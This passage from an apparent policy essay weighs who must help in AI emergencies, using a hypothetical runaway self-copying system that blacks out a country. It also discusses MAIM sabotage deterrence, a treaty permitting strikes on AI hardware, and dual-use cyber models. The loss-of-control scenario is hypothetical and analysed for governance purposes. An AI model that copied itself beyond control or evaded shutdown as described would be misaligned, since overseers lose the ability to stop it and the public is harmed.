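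Suppose Brill rents its servers from a cloud company called Halden, which could threaten to cut Brill off unless Brill hands over its designs. If Brill is still sending out the faulty update from Halden's servers, Halden is contributing to the harm, and Ruggie would agree that it must act. If Brill uses the servers only for its payroll, Halden contributes nothing to the harm. Wood could still say that Halden has a responsibility to press Brill, because the two have a business relationship and a phone call takes little effort. Under Ruggie's 2008 approach, that call would be voluntary.

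The gap between them narrowed later. Wood points out that Ruggie's 2011 Guiding Principles tell companies to try to prevent harm "directly linked" to their operations, products or services through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it. Wood reads this as a modest form of leverage-based responsibility, though it would probably still not cover the payroll servers.

Arden's case is different because leverage in this debate means power over *other* agents, and Arden's most important power is to write the fix itself. Arden could be connected with Corvia under Wood's first condition, since the danger comes from its own industry's technology, but the link is weak. The duty to rescue is a firmer basis for Arden's duty, as it is owed even to strangers if the need is urgent enough. A theory of leverage is more useful for working out what chip makers, cloud companies and large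 customers owe, because few of them could write a fix but several could make someone else cooperate.

### O'Neill on companies where states are weak

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes primary agents of justice, which can decide how justice works in a society and assign tasks to other agents, from secondary agents, which contribute mostly by obeying the primary agents' rules. The primary agent is usually a well-run state. Companies in such a state can do most of what justice requires of them by obeying the law, paying taxes and treating people fairly.

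The distinction starts to break down where the state is too weak to do its part. O'Neill argues that we should then look at the capabilities of the other agents present. A large company in a weak state may be able to insist on safe working conditions, refuse to pay bribes and press officials to behave better. It can't plausibly say that its only responsibility for justice is to obey the law if the law hardly exists. The common claim that companies care only about profit doesn't show what they are able to do.

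Corvia's government has the authority to order repairs but lacks the skill to write the fix. Under O'Neill's reasoning, Arden could write it without taking over any of the government's authority. A company's duty should grow only where the state lacks a capability. If Corvia's regulator also collapsed, Arden might have to contact operators directly, which it should not do while the regulator is working.

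Wood also criticises O'Neill's idea that agents have obligations to everyone whose actions they take for granted in their own activity. Someone who buys a shirt, for example, takes for granted the work of cotton growers, weavers and drivers. Wood thinks this idea is too broad for assigning duties to individual companies. It is also too broad in an AI emergency, since nearly every modern business depends on electricity and software that strangers maintain. The idea might support a general duty to contribute to a fund, but Corvia could not use it to decide whom to call.

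### Shareholders, mandates and governments that wait

Arden's directors might say that the $400 million the company would lose belongs to its shareholders. An article by Knowledge at Wharton describes how Dunfee and his colleague David Hess answered this objection. Their main example was Merck, a drug company whose scientists noticed that an animal medicine might treat river blindness, a disease mostly found in poorer African countries. Merck spent ten years developing it for people who could never pay a profitable price, then gave it away and helped deliver it. One dose a year was enough to help.

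Dunfee and Hess thought it short-sighted to call this a misuse of shareholders' property. People praised Merck for it, and managers have to consider what customers and investors think is right. In their view, US company law allows such projects if the company fully discloses them, and managers can ask shareholders to approve a policy in advance. UPS, a parcel company, similarly used its skills to help deliver aid to refugee camps during the Kosovo war.

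This shows that managers *may* help, but Knowledge at Wharton also reports that Dunfee and Hess described such investment as purely voluntary. The argument about governments as trustees can show that managers have a duty to help, since shareholders, like citizens, have duties of their own. If Arden is worth $200 billion, a loss of $400 million is 0.2% of its value, and a shareholder with $10,000 invested loses $20. Most people would think it wrong to refuse $20 to help end a blackout that was killing hundreds a day. The argument is weaker for a small company that the same loss would bankrupt. A policy adopted in advance would help in both cases, because directors can't hold a shareholders' vote while the copies are doubling every six hours.

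The objection about private power is more serious, because nobody elected Arden and a company that saves a country's power supply could ask for a great deal in return. Wood replies that requiring a connection keeps companies from becoming substitute governments, and that using influence responsibly excludes taking over democratic decisions. The first point is less reassuring in an emergency, because the duty to rescue requires no prior connection. Corvia's continued authority over its own networks is a better safeguard, and that authority should also cover what Arden does with the data.

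If Corvia and four other countries ask for help on the same morning, no single government can decide whose hospitals come first. If Arden's managers decided, they might favour the country with the most customers. An international body could set the order, or governments could agree on a rule, such as helping first wherever a day's delay would cause the most deaths.

Ruggie worried that governments would leave their work to companies. Wood answers that a state's duties are independent of a company's, so nothing Arden does excuses Corvia. This is correct as a moral claim, but Ruggie was also predicting how governments behave, and a minister can save money by relying on Arden whether or not she has an excuse. Suppose a competent emergency team would cost Corvia $30 million a year, and Corvia needs one only once a decade. By having no team, Corvia saves $300 million over the decade and leaves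 Arden with a loss of $400 million.

The rescue duty should therefore be temporary, as Ruggie and Telesetsky both suggest, and Arden should be able to bill Corvia afterwards, as Delmar could bill Esk. Refusing help in order to teach ministers a lesson would be much worse, because it would harm the people left without electricity, who did not set the budget.

### Vaccine makers under the Pandemic Agreement

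Governments have tried to agree on numbers for this kind of duty. The WHO, the UN's health agency, describes the Pandemic Agreement that its members adopted on 20 May 2025 as legally binding. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produce it during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share (10% of production), and the WHO could buy the rest of it at affordable prices.

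A share of production measures ability better than Dunfee's averages of social spending, because it rises with what the company can make. But it doesn't measure need. If the countries relying on the WHO had half the world's population and got no other doses, they would receive a quarter as many doses per person as the other half.

The agreement would bind the states that join it, but not drug companies directly. A manufacturer would owe its 20% only after signing a contract with the WHO, and governments have not finished the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing that is meant to contain the rules for those contracts. Under the annex's system, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and companies that used them would share the resulting products. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, the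 agreement can't open for signature until the annex is ready, so it does not yet bind any state.

| Date | State of the talks |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | WHO members adopt the agreement without the annex |
| May 2026 | The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, meets again without a final annex |
| July 2026 | A seventh round of talks ends without consensus |
| September 2026 | An eighth round ends without consensus |
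| November 2026 | Members aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027 |

The November target comes from WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If the Assembly accepts the annex in November, countries will still have to sign and ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

The central dispute is over which users of pathogen data must make binding promises, and what they must promise. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit* reports that developed countries want to let companies use genetic sequences anonymously. They have also resisted making every user sign an enforceable contract. Developing countries fear handing over their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines that companies make from it. Governments also disagree about set-asides in health emergencies that fall short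 of a pandemic, licences to make the products elsewhere, and payments from companies' revenue.

Anonymous access would make the duty very hard to enforce. Suppose two companies use the same sequence to develop a vaccine. One signs a contract and gives away 10% of its doses, while the other downloads the sequence anonymously and sells everything. The honest company has put itself at a disadvantage, and the WHO may never find out what its rival used. Developed countries fairly point out that waiting for a signature delays scientists by days, but companies could sign a standard contract years before an outbreak and then use new sequences at once.

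Blame for the delay is disputed. Hindustan Times cites the Third World Network, a non-profit organisation, as complaining that rich countries have tried to hold developing ones responsible. The organisation's calmer October article, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), reported that views were converging, although there was no consensus. The September talks covered what countries must do after detecting a pathogen, which laboratories and databases take part, and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. Several delegations saw no reason to rush because so much else depended on these points.

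Dunfee would require a capable company to help even if it had received nothing from the victims, whereas the annex would offer manufacturers data in exchange for doses. An exchange is easier to enforce because each side can withhold something. But it would not cover a company that developed a vaccine without using the system, however many lives the vaccine could save. For such a company, governments would have to rely on Dunfee's rescue duty or their own laws.

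### AI models that can both attack and defend

The exchange depends on vaccine doses hardly ever being dangerous in the wrong hands, which is not true of powerful AI models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the strongest cyber abilities of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help the software's owner repair them or help a criminal exploit them. Withholding such a model from defenders may leave them exposed, but releasing it to everyone may cause the attacks the company hoped to prevent.

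Under Dunfee's principle, a developer in this position has a rare ability and should make its best efforts to help potential victims. It is also less of a bystander than a drug company facing AIDS, because drug companies did not create HIV, whereas a developer that trains a model with dangerous abilities adds to the risk that somebody will steal it, misuse it or build another like it. The developer therefore has reason to help defenders even before an attack, and to sacrifice more than a pure rescuer would have to. Under Wood's conditions, it would have a strong connection with the danger because its product is part of that danger.

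A developer must also decide who gets access first. Suppose it can safely admit fifty organisations and expects criminals to have a comparable model in six months. It could admit fifty large banks, which would pay well and already employ many security experts. Or it could admit fifty groups that write widely used software, including volunteers who maintain free programs. If each group's program runs on a million computers, repairing that program could protect all million. Admitting the software groups should therefore do far more good than admitting the banks.

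Even that choice can hurt those left out. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. A bank installs the fix overnight, but a rural hospital with no technical staff may take months and is in more danger until it does. As with Brill's copies, finding the fix is a best-effort task, while installing it is closer to a weakest-link task. A developer that speeds up the first should therefore help with the second, for instance by giving software makers time to warn hospitals and by paying for people to help hospitals install the fix.

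Reasonable terms of access would require users to run the model only on systems that they own or have permission to test, to keep records, and to tell software makers privately about any weakness that affects others. The last condition matters most when the user is a government, because a security agency might prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it against a rival state. Access given for defence would then have helped an attack. A developer that can't check how a government uses its model has a good reason to refuse direct access.

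A developer that sells access to rich companies at a profit should not count those sales towards what it owes. Free access for volunteers and poorer hospitals would count, ideally valued at what it costs the developer to supply.

These decisions give a private company the power that worried Ruggie. A developer that chooses which governments may test their networks first partly decides which countries will be safe first. Its home government may also press it to favour allies. Publishing the criteria for access would help, as would letting an outside body hear complaints from those the developer turns away. Particular weaknesses would still have to stay secret, so outsiders would have to trust somebody with the details.

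A developer that refuses a country access to its model can still help that country. It can run the model itself, look for weaknesses in the software that the country's hospitals and power stations use, and send the results to whoever can repair them. This would take more staff time than handing out accounts, and the country would have to trust a foreign company with information about its systems. But it could protect a government that nobody would trust with the model, and a small one like Corvia's, which might not know how to use it.

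## Humanitarian and military intervention as a model

Corvia's government wants its power back and will accept help from almost anyone. Other governments refuse help, and some are themselves the danger. Diplomats and philosophers have long argued about what outsiders should do in such cases, mostly with mass atrocities in mind. Their answers might also serve as a model for AI emergencies.

### The responsibility to protect

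In 2001, an international commission co-chaired by Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, published the report *The Responsibility to Protect*. Governments had spent the 1990s disputing whether they had a *right* to intervene in other countries. The commission asked instead who was responsible for protecting the victims. It concluded that a government must protect its own people, and that the rest of the world has a secondary responsibility to protect them when their government is unable or unwilling to do so.

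The review essay *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect* (2010) traces this idea to Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat who described sovereignty as a form of responsibility. Deng worried more that outsiders would do nothing than that they would intervene too much. He wanted weak states to invite help, and thought they would reject his idea if it seemed meant only to punish them.

World leaders endorsed a narrower version of the principle at a United Nations summit in 2005. In paragraph 138 of the summit's outcome document, each state accepts a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should encourage and help it to do so. Under paragraph 139, other states should use peaceful means first. If those are inadequate and a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its people, other states are "prepared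 to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case and by force if necessary.

The document therefore gives the primary duty to a particular government but doesn't specify who holds the backup duty. "Prepared to" is also weaker than "obliged to". The commission had not named a backup either, though it preferred that the Security Council authorise any use of force. Pattison, whose test for choosing an intervener puts effectiveness first, gives two further reasons for naming an intervener. Campaigners would know whose willingness and capacity they had to increase, and a leader planning an atrocity might hesitate if he knew who would intervene.

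### When force is justified

The commission proposed conditions for using force, which the 2005 summit did not adopt. They resemble the traditional conditions for a just war:

1. There is a just cause, such as large-scale killing that has begun or is imminent.
2. Force is a last resort, meaning there are good grounds to think that milder measures would fail.
3. The force is proportionate, so it is no larger or longer than protecting people requires.
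4. It has reasonable prospects of success and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.
5. The right authority approves it, preferably the Security Council.

The commission also required that an intervention's main purpose be to stop the suffering. An intervention has to meet all the conditions, so even a terrible crime does not justify a war with no hope of success.

People disagree most about who may authorize an intervention. Pattison gives the UN Security Council's legal approval little weight, because the Council represents the world poorly and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect* argues that the Council is still the best available way to stop each powerful state from deciding for itself what counts as a threat. The veto will sometimes block a justified rescue, but states allowed to bypass the Council in those cases will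 probably also bypass it to intervene without justification.

### Rwanda in 1994

Between April and July 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and civilians killed about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The UN already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country. In January their commander, Roméo Dallaire, had told UN headquarters about hidden weapons and an informant's warning of plans to kill Tutsi. After soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers in April, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council voted to reduce the force to 270.

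In May the Council reversed its decision and authorised 5,500 troops. Few of them had arrived when a rebel army ended the genocide in July. A separate French force came in late June and protected some people, but most of the victims had already died.

By May the mission had legal authority, but no state had a duty to supply soldiers, so a government could vote for the mission and send nobody. The volunteer's dilemma explains only part of this failure, because it assumes that each agent would rather carry out the rescue alone than see no rescue, and most governments thought they had little at stake in Rwanda. Naming one government as responsible would have made that government easier to blame, but it might still have refused unless others shared the cost or the risk.

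### Libya in 2011

In February 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's government used force against an uprising in Libya. By mid-March his troops were approaching Benghazi, a rebel-held city of more than half a million people, and he had threatened to show its defenders no mercy. On 17 March the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, while Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained.

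American, British and French aircraft stopped the advance within days, and NATO then took command. The bombing continued for seven months, until rebels had captured and killed Gaddafi. Russia, China and other critics argued that NATO had gone beyond its mandate to protect civilians and used it to change the government. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France had written in April that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. Their defenders can say, perhaps correctly, that civilians would not have been safe while he still had an army, but this reading of the mandate sets no clear limit on the use of force.

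Rival governments and militias then fought in Libya for years. The aftermath shows that people who plan an intervention should also plan for what follows, a duty the 2001 commission had called the responsibility to rebuild. It doesn't prove that intervening was wrong, because nobody can know how many people would have died if Gaddafi had taken Benghazi.

Brazil responded by proposing that the Council monitor how states use the force it authorises. *Where to Protect?* (2021) notes that even an authorised intervention can provoke a backlash that weakens support for protecting people by force. An intervener that exceeds its mandate may therefore also harm the victims of later atrocities.

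### Choosing among simultaneous crises

Even a state that accepts its duty to help may not know whom to help first. In 2013 Barack Obama asked how he should weigh the tens of thousands killed in Syria against those dying in Congo. When *Where to Protect?* appeared, one monitoring group listed twenty populations at risk of atrocities.

Critics often accuse interveners of being selective. They ask why NATO acted in Kosovo in 1999 when nobody had acted in Rwanda, or why it bombed Libya's government but not Syria's. Defenders usually reply that force may help in one place and make things worse in another, and that helping some victims is better than helping none. *Where to Protect?* accepts both replies but points out that neither justifies the choice when a state could have helped in either place. Doing some good in a small crisis may be wrong if the same effort would have done much more in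 a large one.

The essay's starting point is what it calls the basic maximization model, which is to go wherever the effort would save the most lives. Suppose a government has one team and three requests for help:

| Crisis | People who will die without help | Effect of the team | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | Prevents 5% of deaths | 5,000 |
| Second | 30,000 | Prevents 40% of deaths | 12,000 |
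| Third | 40,000 | Prevents 50% alone, but another state's team is already there and will do most of this | 2,000 |

The team should go to the second crisis, although it is the smallest. The third would have been the priority if nobody else had responded, so states need to tell each other where they are going.

Counting lives leaves out other considerations, such as whether a state helped cause one of the crises. States that invaded Iraq in 2003, for instance, might owe more to people in that region even if they could save more lives elsewhere. It is also unclear how to compare an urgent threat with one that will kill more people over a decade.

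Crossley (2020), in *Consistency, Protection, Responsibility*, argues that selectivity is harder to defend now that states have many ways to protect people besides war. A government that can't safely send troops can still offer diplomacy, relief or refuge. States must still choose whom to help, since diplomats and relief money are scarce too, but doing nothing is much harder to excuse. Similarly, an AI company with only one expert team could send it to one country and give the others written instructions and phone support.

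### How AI emergencies differ from atrocities

| | Mass atrocity | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Usually a deliberate campaign by a government or armed group | Misuse, accident or loss of control, perhaps with nobody intending harm |
| Evidence | Witnesses, refugees, graves and satellite images | Computer logs and test results that few outsiders can see or interpret |
| Speed | Days to years | Possibly hours to weeks |
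| Location | A territory with victims in it | A company's data centres, with copies and victims perhaps in many countries |
| Authority | The home state, then the Security Council | The developer's home state and every state with affected computers, with no agreed backup |
| Means of response | Diplomacy, sanctions, relief, peacekeepers and troops | Shutdown, repairs, disconnection and technical help, with force only in extreme cases |

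The order of duties in humanitarian intervention applies well to AI emergencies. The state where a dangerous system is running should stop it, other states should help if asked, and a collective body should step in if the first state can't or won't act. For an AI emergency, that body needs to be named in advance and given a deadline for stepping in, because waiting until the state's failure is "manifest" could mean waiting until the system has spread. The requirement that an intervention be effective also applies, since a legitimate team that can't remove the copies wouldn't help Corvia.

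Some of the differences make coercion less useful, because a government with a runaway AI system on its territory usually wants to stop it, while an army committing genocide wants to continue. Deng's emphasis on invited help therefore suits an accident better than the later emphasis on force. A government might still hide an accident or refuse help out of pride, as Myanmar's rulers did after a cyclone in 2008. France's foreign minister suggested delivering aid without their consent under the responsibility to protect, but other governments objected that the doctrine did not cover natural disasters. By the same reasoning, it would not cover most AI accidents.

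Nuclear weapons are a larger obstacle. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto. A military attack on either would have poor prospects by the commission's standards, because a nuclear war could kill far more people than the attack was meant to save. For similar reasons, few people proposed fighting Russia over its conduct in Chechnya in the 1990s. The responsibility to protect does not commit states to using force against everyone, and it is least useful against the countries where the most capable AI is being built.

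Private ownership creates another difficulty. A data centre running a dangerous model may also host hospital records and payment systems, so destroying it would hurt people unconnected to the danger. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks whether AI companies and scientists would become lawful targets if their systems supported a war. Asking the company or its cloud provider to switch off the relevant machines would usually be wiser than attacking the data centre.

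The last difference is timing. Interveners often act on a forecast, as they did in Benghazi, but soldiers approaching a city are better evidence of coming harm than a training run that might produce a dangerous model next year. Stopping the training run is prevention rather than response, but it belongs here because some writers argue that once harm from such a model becomes visible, nobody will be able to stop it.

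### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain dangerous AI projects called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner overwhelming power.

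Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could probably dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, and it might also lose control of the system.
3. Those rivals can already damage AI projects, which need huge data centres and fragile supply chains.
4. Therefore states will be inclined to sabotage such projects, and rules for doing so would be safer than improvising.

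They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It adds that such deterrence is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing.

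#### Why it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim would retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations mathematically. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy's arsenal with probability π. Success is worth *V*, failure brings a retaliatory strike that costs *D*, and the attempt itself costs *I*. Attacking pays only if

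π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and the strike has a 50% chance of success, victory has to be worth more than 102 for attacking to make sense. If the chance falls to 5%, it has to be worth more than 1,920. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking unattractive by lowering its chance of success, and each side can safely wait.

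In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is unsafe for the follower, which loses everything and cannot retaliate if the leader succeeds, and shares in the disaster if the leader loses control of its system. This result assumes that the winner gains total dominance. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either the United States or China could get so far ahead, because their capabilities seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

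They also stress that MAIM needs no retaliation because it disrupts a project before the project succeeds. This answers the complaint that MAIM lacks a second strike. But it raises a different problem, because a state that relies on acting first must interpret what it sees correctly.

#### False alarms

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states are likely to misread each other. An American analyst might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence when it is only expanding ordinary cloud services. States could also miss a real breakthrough. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced its need for hardware that outsiders could count.

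False alarms can outnumber real ones even when monitoring is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large projects are dangerous, and analysts identify 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would flag 18 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones, so if a state sabotaged every flagged project, 73% of its targets would be harmless.

Fear of sabotage could also lead to more sabotage. If each side expects an attack as soon as it seems close to success, each has a reason to attack first. Spying makes matters worse, since a spy who can check a rival's progress can often steal its research too.

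Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the race itself. In their view, states would attack on bad information with or without MAIM, and MAIM would add inspections, regular talks and a series of milder steps before violence. This is a good reply if states would attack anyway, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and cyber units routinely prepare such operations. But preparing an attack is very different from ordering one, so a public doctrine of sabotage could make attacks more likely while leaders are still complacent.

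#### Red lines and escalation

Other critics object that nobody knows what would trigger sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which is an obvious line to cross. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence requires a clearly communicated line and a credible threat. It concludes that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

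Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because a company that automates a little more of its research each month may not know when it has crossed the threshold, whereas a state knows when it has switched off another country's power grid.

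Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because a state that stops loses its project, just as it would if a rival destroyed it. Suppose a project is worth 100 if it succeeds and would cost another 10 to continue. Even if sabotage cuts its chance of success to 30%, continuing has an expected value of 20, while stopping is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could still slow the project and force its owner to spend heavily on defences. That would delay the state, but it would still be racing, and its project would be better defended.

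*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence probably temporary, since better algorithms and chips will make projects easier to hide. It also acknowledges that an unrestrained race risks escalation. A less confrontational approach is to reduce the fear that leads states to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing its adversaries that it would not use an AI advantage to trample them. But a promise of restraint is hard to verify and would be least convincing when the advantage was greatest.

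### An agreement that allows force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty instead of a standoff. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, believe that superintelligence built with current methods could plausibly kill everyone. Because a single project anywhere would be enough to do so, they want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop such projects everywhere, perhaps for decades.

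The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold that Schwab and colleagues used to define a frontier developer. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A state that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The other state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If this failed, the coalition's Executive Council could order an inspection, and the suspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the order.

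Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against members and non-members alike, ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. The draft has most of the conditions for humanitarian force:

| Condition | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Just cause | Credible evidence of a present or imminent violation aimed at superintelligence |
| Last resort | Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, except in emergencies |
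| Proportionality | Necessary and proportionate action that minimises harm to civilians where practical |
| Prospects of success | No explicit requirement |
| Authority | Any member may act, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards |

It also addresses both complaints about Libya. An acting state may not use the threat as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory, and it must publish the conditions under which it will stop. These terms would have made it much harder for the NATO governments to extend their campaign.

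The parts on authority and emergencies are the weakest. A state that believes superintelligence is imminent will consider the situation urgent, so it could skip the milder measures and judge its own evidence. A review that later condemns a mistaken strike can't undo it. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

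Members also promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action. That promise would not bind states outside the agreement, which may be the most likely targets. A nuclear-armed member also might not keep it if its data centres were attacked. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraqi weapons sites in 1998 and Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

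Inspecting the two leading powers would also be difficult. The United States and China would be the Executive Council's only initial members, and the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Each could still use its own satellites and spies, and each would receive all the coalition's information.

Scher and colleagues respond to the general worry about force by arguing that an explicit threat deters violations and that written rules make abuse less likely. They regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. A reader who accepts that figure and thinks a halt would remove most of the risk may find some danger of escalation worth bearing, but one who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that a strike could start a nuclear war, will judge the same article reckless. Scher and colleagues also admit that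 governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

The agreement would do little to help Corvia, because it is designed to stop large training projects and allows five days for an explanation. That is a short time for a treaty, but Brill's copies double every six hours, so one infected computer would become about a million in that time.

### When one mistaken agent is enough

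Too few states were willing to act in Rwanda, but when any one of several agents can take a drastic step alone, the danger may be that one of them does so too readily.

Suppose five companies could each release a program that spreads through networks and deletes Brill's copies. The program would also crash hospital equipment, and on balance nobody should release it. Each company judges this independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the program is 41%. With ten companies, it would be 65%.

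The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if every company means well and is right nine times out of ten, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. The philosophers suggest that agents in this position should defer somewhat to the group's judgement. A company that alone wants to act should consider whether the other four have noticed something it missed.

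This is almost the reverse of the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone knows that somebody should act. Here, the agents disagree about whether anybody should, and one can impose its mistake on the rest. Both problems get worse as the group grows, but their remedies conflict. Encouraging each agent to act reduces the risk that nobody does, but increases the risk that one acts when it shouldn't.

One compromise is to require several agents to agree. The table assumes that each of the five agents judges independently, with a 10% chance of favouring a harmful action and an 80% chance of favouring a beneficial one.

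| Agents who must agree | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 1% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | Less than 0.1% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of the five to agree prevents nearly all the mistakes and still allows most of the good actions. Requiring all five is much worse because it blocks two-thirds of the good actions. The rule in the first row resembles a system in which any state may sabotage a project it fears, and the rule in the last row resembles the Security Council veto. A body that could authorise force against an AI project would do better with a rule between these two.

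These figures depend on the judgements being independent. If all five agents rely on the same mistaken intelligence report, they will probably make the same mistake, and counting votes will hardly help. At least one of them should therefore check the evidence against a separate source.

Voting also takes time, and many useful steps do not require a vote. Warning other countries, disconnecting one's own network and offering engineers are easy and mostly reversible, so any agent should feel free to take these steps at once. For these, the greater danger is usually that nobody acts. Releasing a program that enters other people's computers, or bombing a data centre, can do irreversible harm, so one agent's confidence should not be enough to justify it. Governments could choose the voters before an emergency and keep them on call, so that three of five could approve a drastic step within an hour.

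## What law requires of states and AI developers

Even if Arden ought to help Corvia, Corvia's ministers will want to know whether anyone legally has to. The answer depends on what they are asking for, because the law treats four duties separately. A duty to prevent requires an agent to stop its activities, or those it controls, from doing harm. A duty to notify requires it to warn those in danger, a duty to assist requires it to help, and a duty to repair requires whoever did wrong to undo the damage or pay for it. An agent can owe one of these duties without owing the others. For example, Brill might have to report the runaway system to a regulator at home but not have to warn Corvia.

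The table shows the law as of December 2026. It uses nuclear accidents as the example for two of the states' duties because the treaties on such accidents are unusually clear.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | How quickly | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | States | States that activities under their control could seriously harm | Once they know, or should know, of the risk | No fine, but see "repair" |
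| Prevent | Developers of the most capable models | The public, through regulators in the EU and California | Before release and afterwards | Fines |
| Notify | A state that has a nuclear accident | Other states at risk, and the IAEA | "Forthwith" | None in the treaty |
| Notify | Developers of the most capable models | Regulators in the EU and California, and in New York from 2027 | Between 24 hours and 15 days | Fines |
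| Assist | A state that receives a request after a nuclear accident | The state asking for help | A prompt answer, which may be no | None in the treaty |
| Assist | AI developers | Nobody, under any of these AI laws | No deadline | None |
| Repair | A state that broke an international duty | The states it injured | No fixed deadline | Reparation, which a court can order only if it has jurisdiction |
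| Repair | AI developers | Victims who can prove a claim | After a settlement or judgment | Damages |

### Harm that crosses a border

Under a long-standing rule of international law, a state must not let anyone use its territory to do serious harm to another state. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, although a private company owned the smelter. Similarly, Brill's home state could not avoid responsibility just because Brill is a company.

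A later case was closer to an emergency. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It later ordered Albania to pay compensation. A state can therefore have a duty to warn others about a danger it did not create. If Brill's home government knew that the system was spreading from data centres on its soil, it would be in much the same position as Albania.

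But a government might not know. The rule therefore requires due diligence, which means taking the precautions that a responsible government with the same resources would take. A state can meet this standard even if its precautions fail. Suppose Brill's home state inspects AI companies and can order them to stop, but misses a well-hidden fault. It may have done enough even though Corvia lost power. It would not have done enough if it had ignored three warnings from its own inspectors.

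Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence covers software. In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on cross-border harm that would require a state to notify others of an emergency "without delay". The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". The commission's usual examples were factories and dams. A blackout is a physical consequence, but code copying itself between computers is a less clear case. The United States and the United Kingdom both said in 2021 that they did not see enough evidence of a binding due diligence rule for activities in cyberspace. The American position matters most because so many frontier developers are based in the United States.

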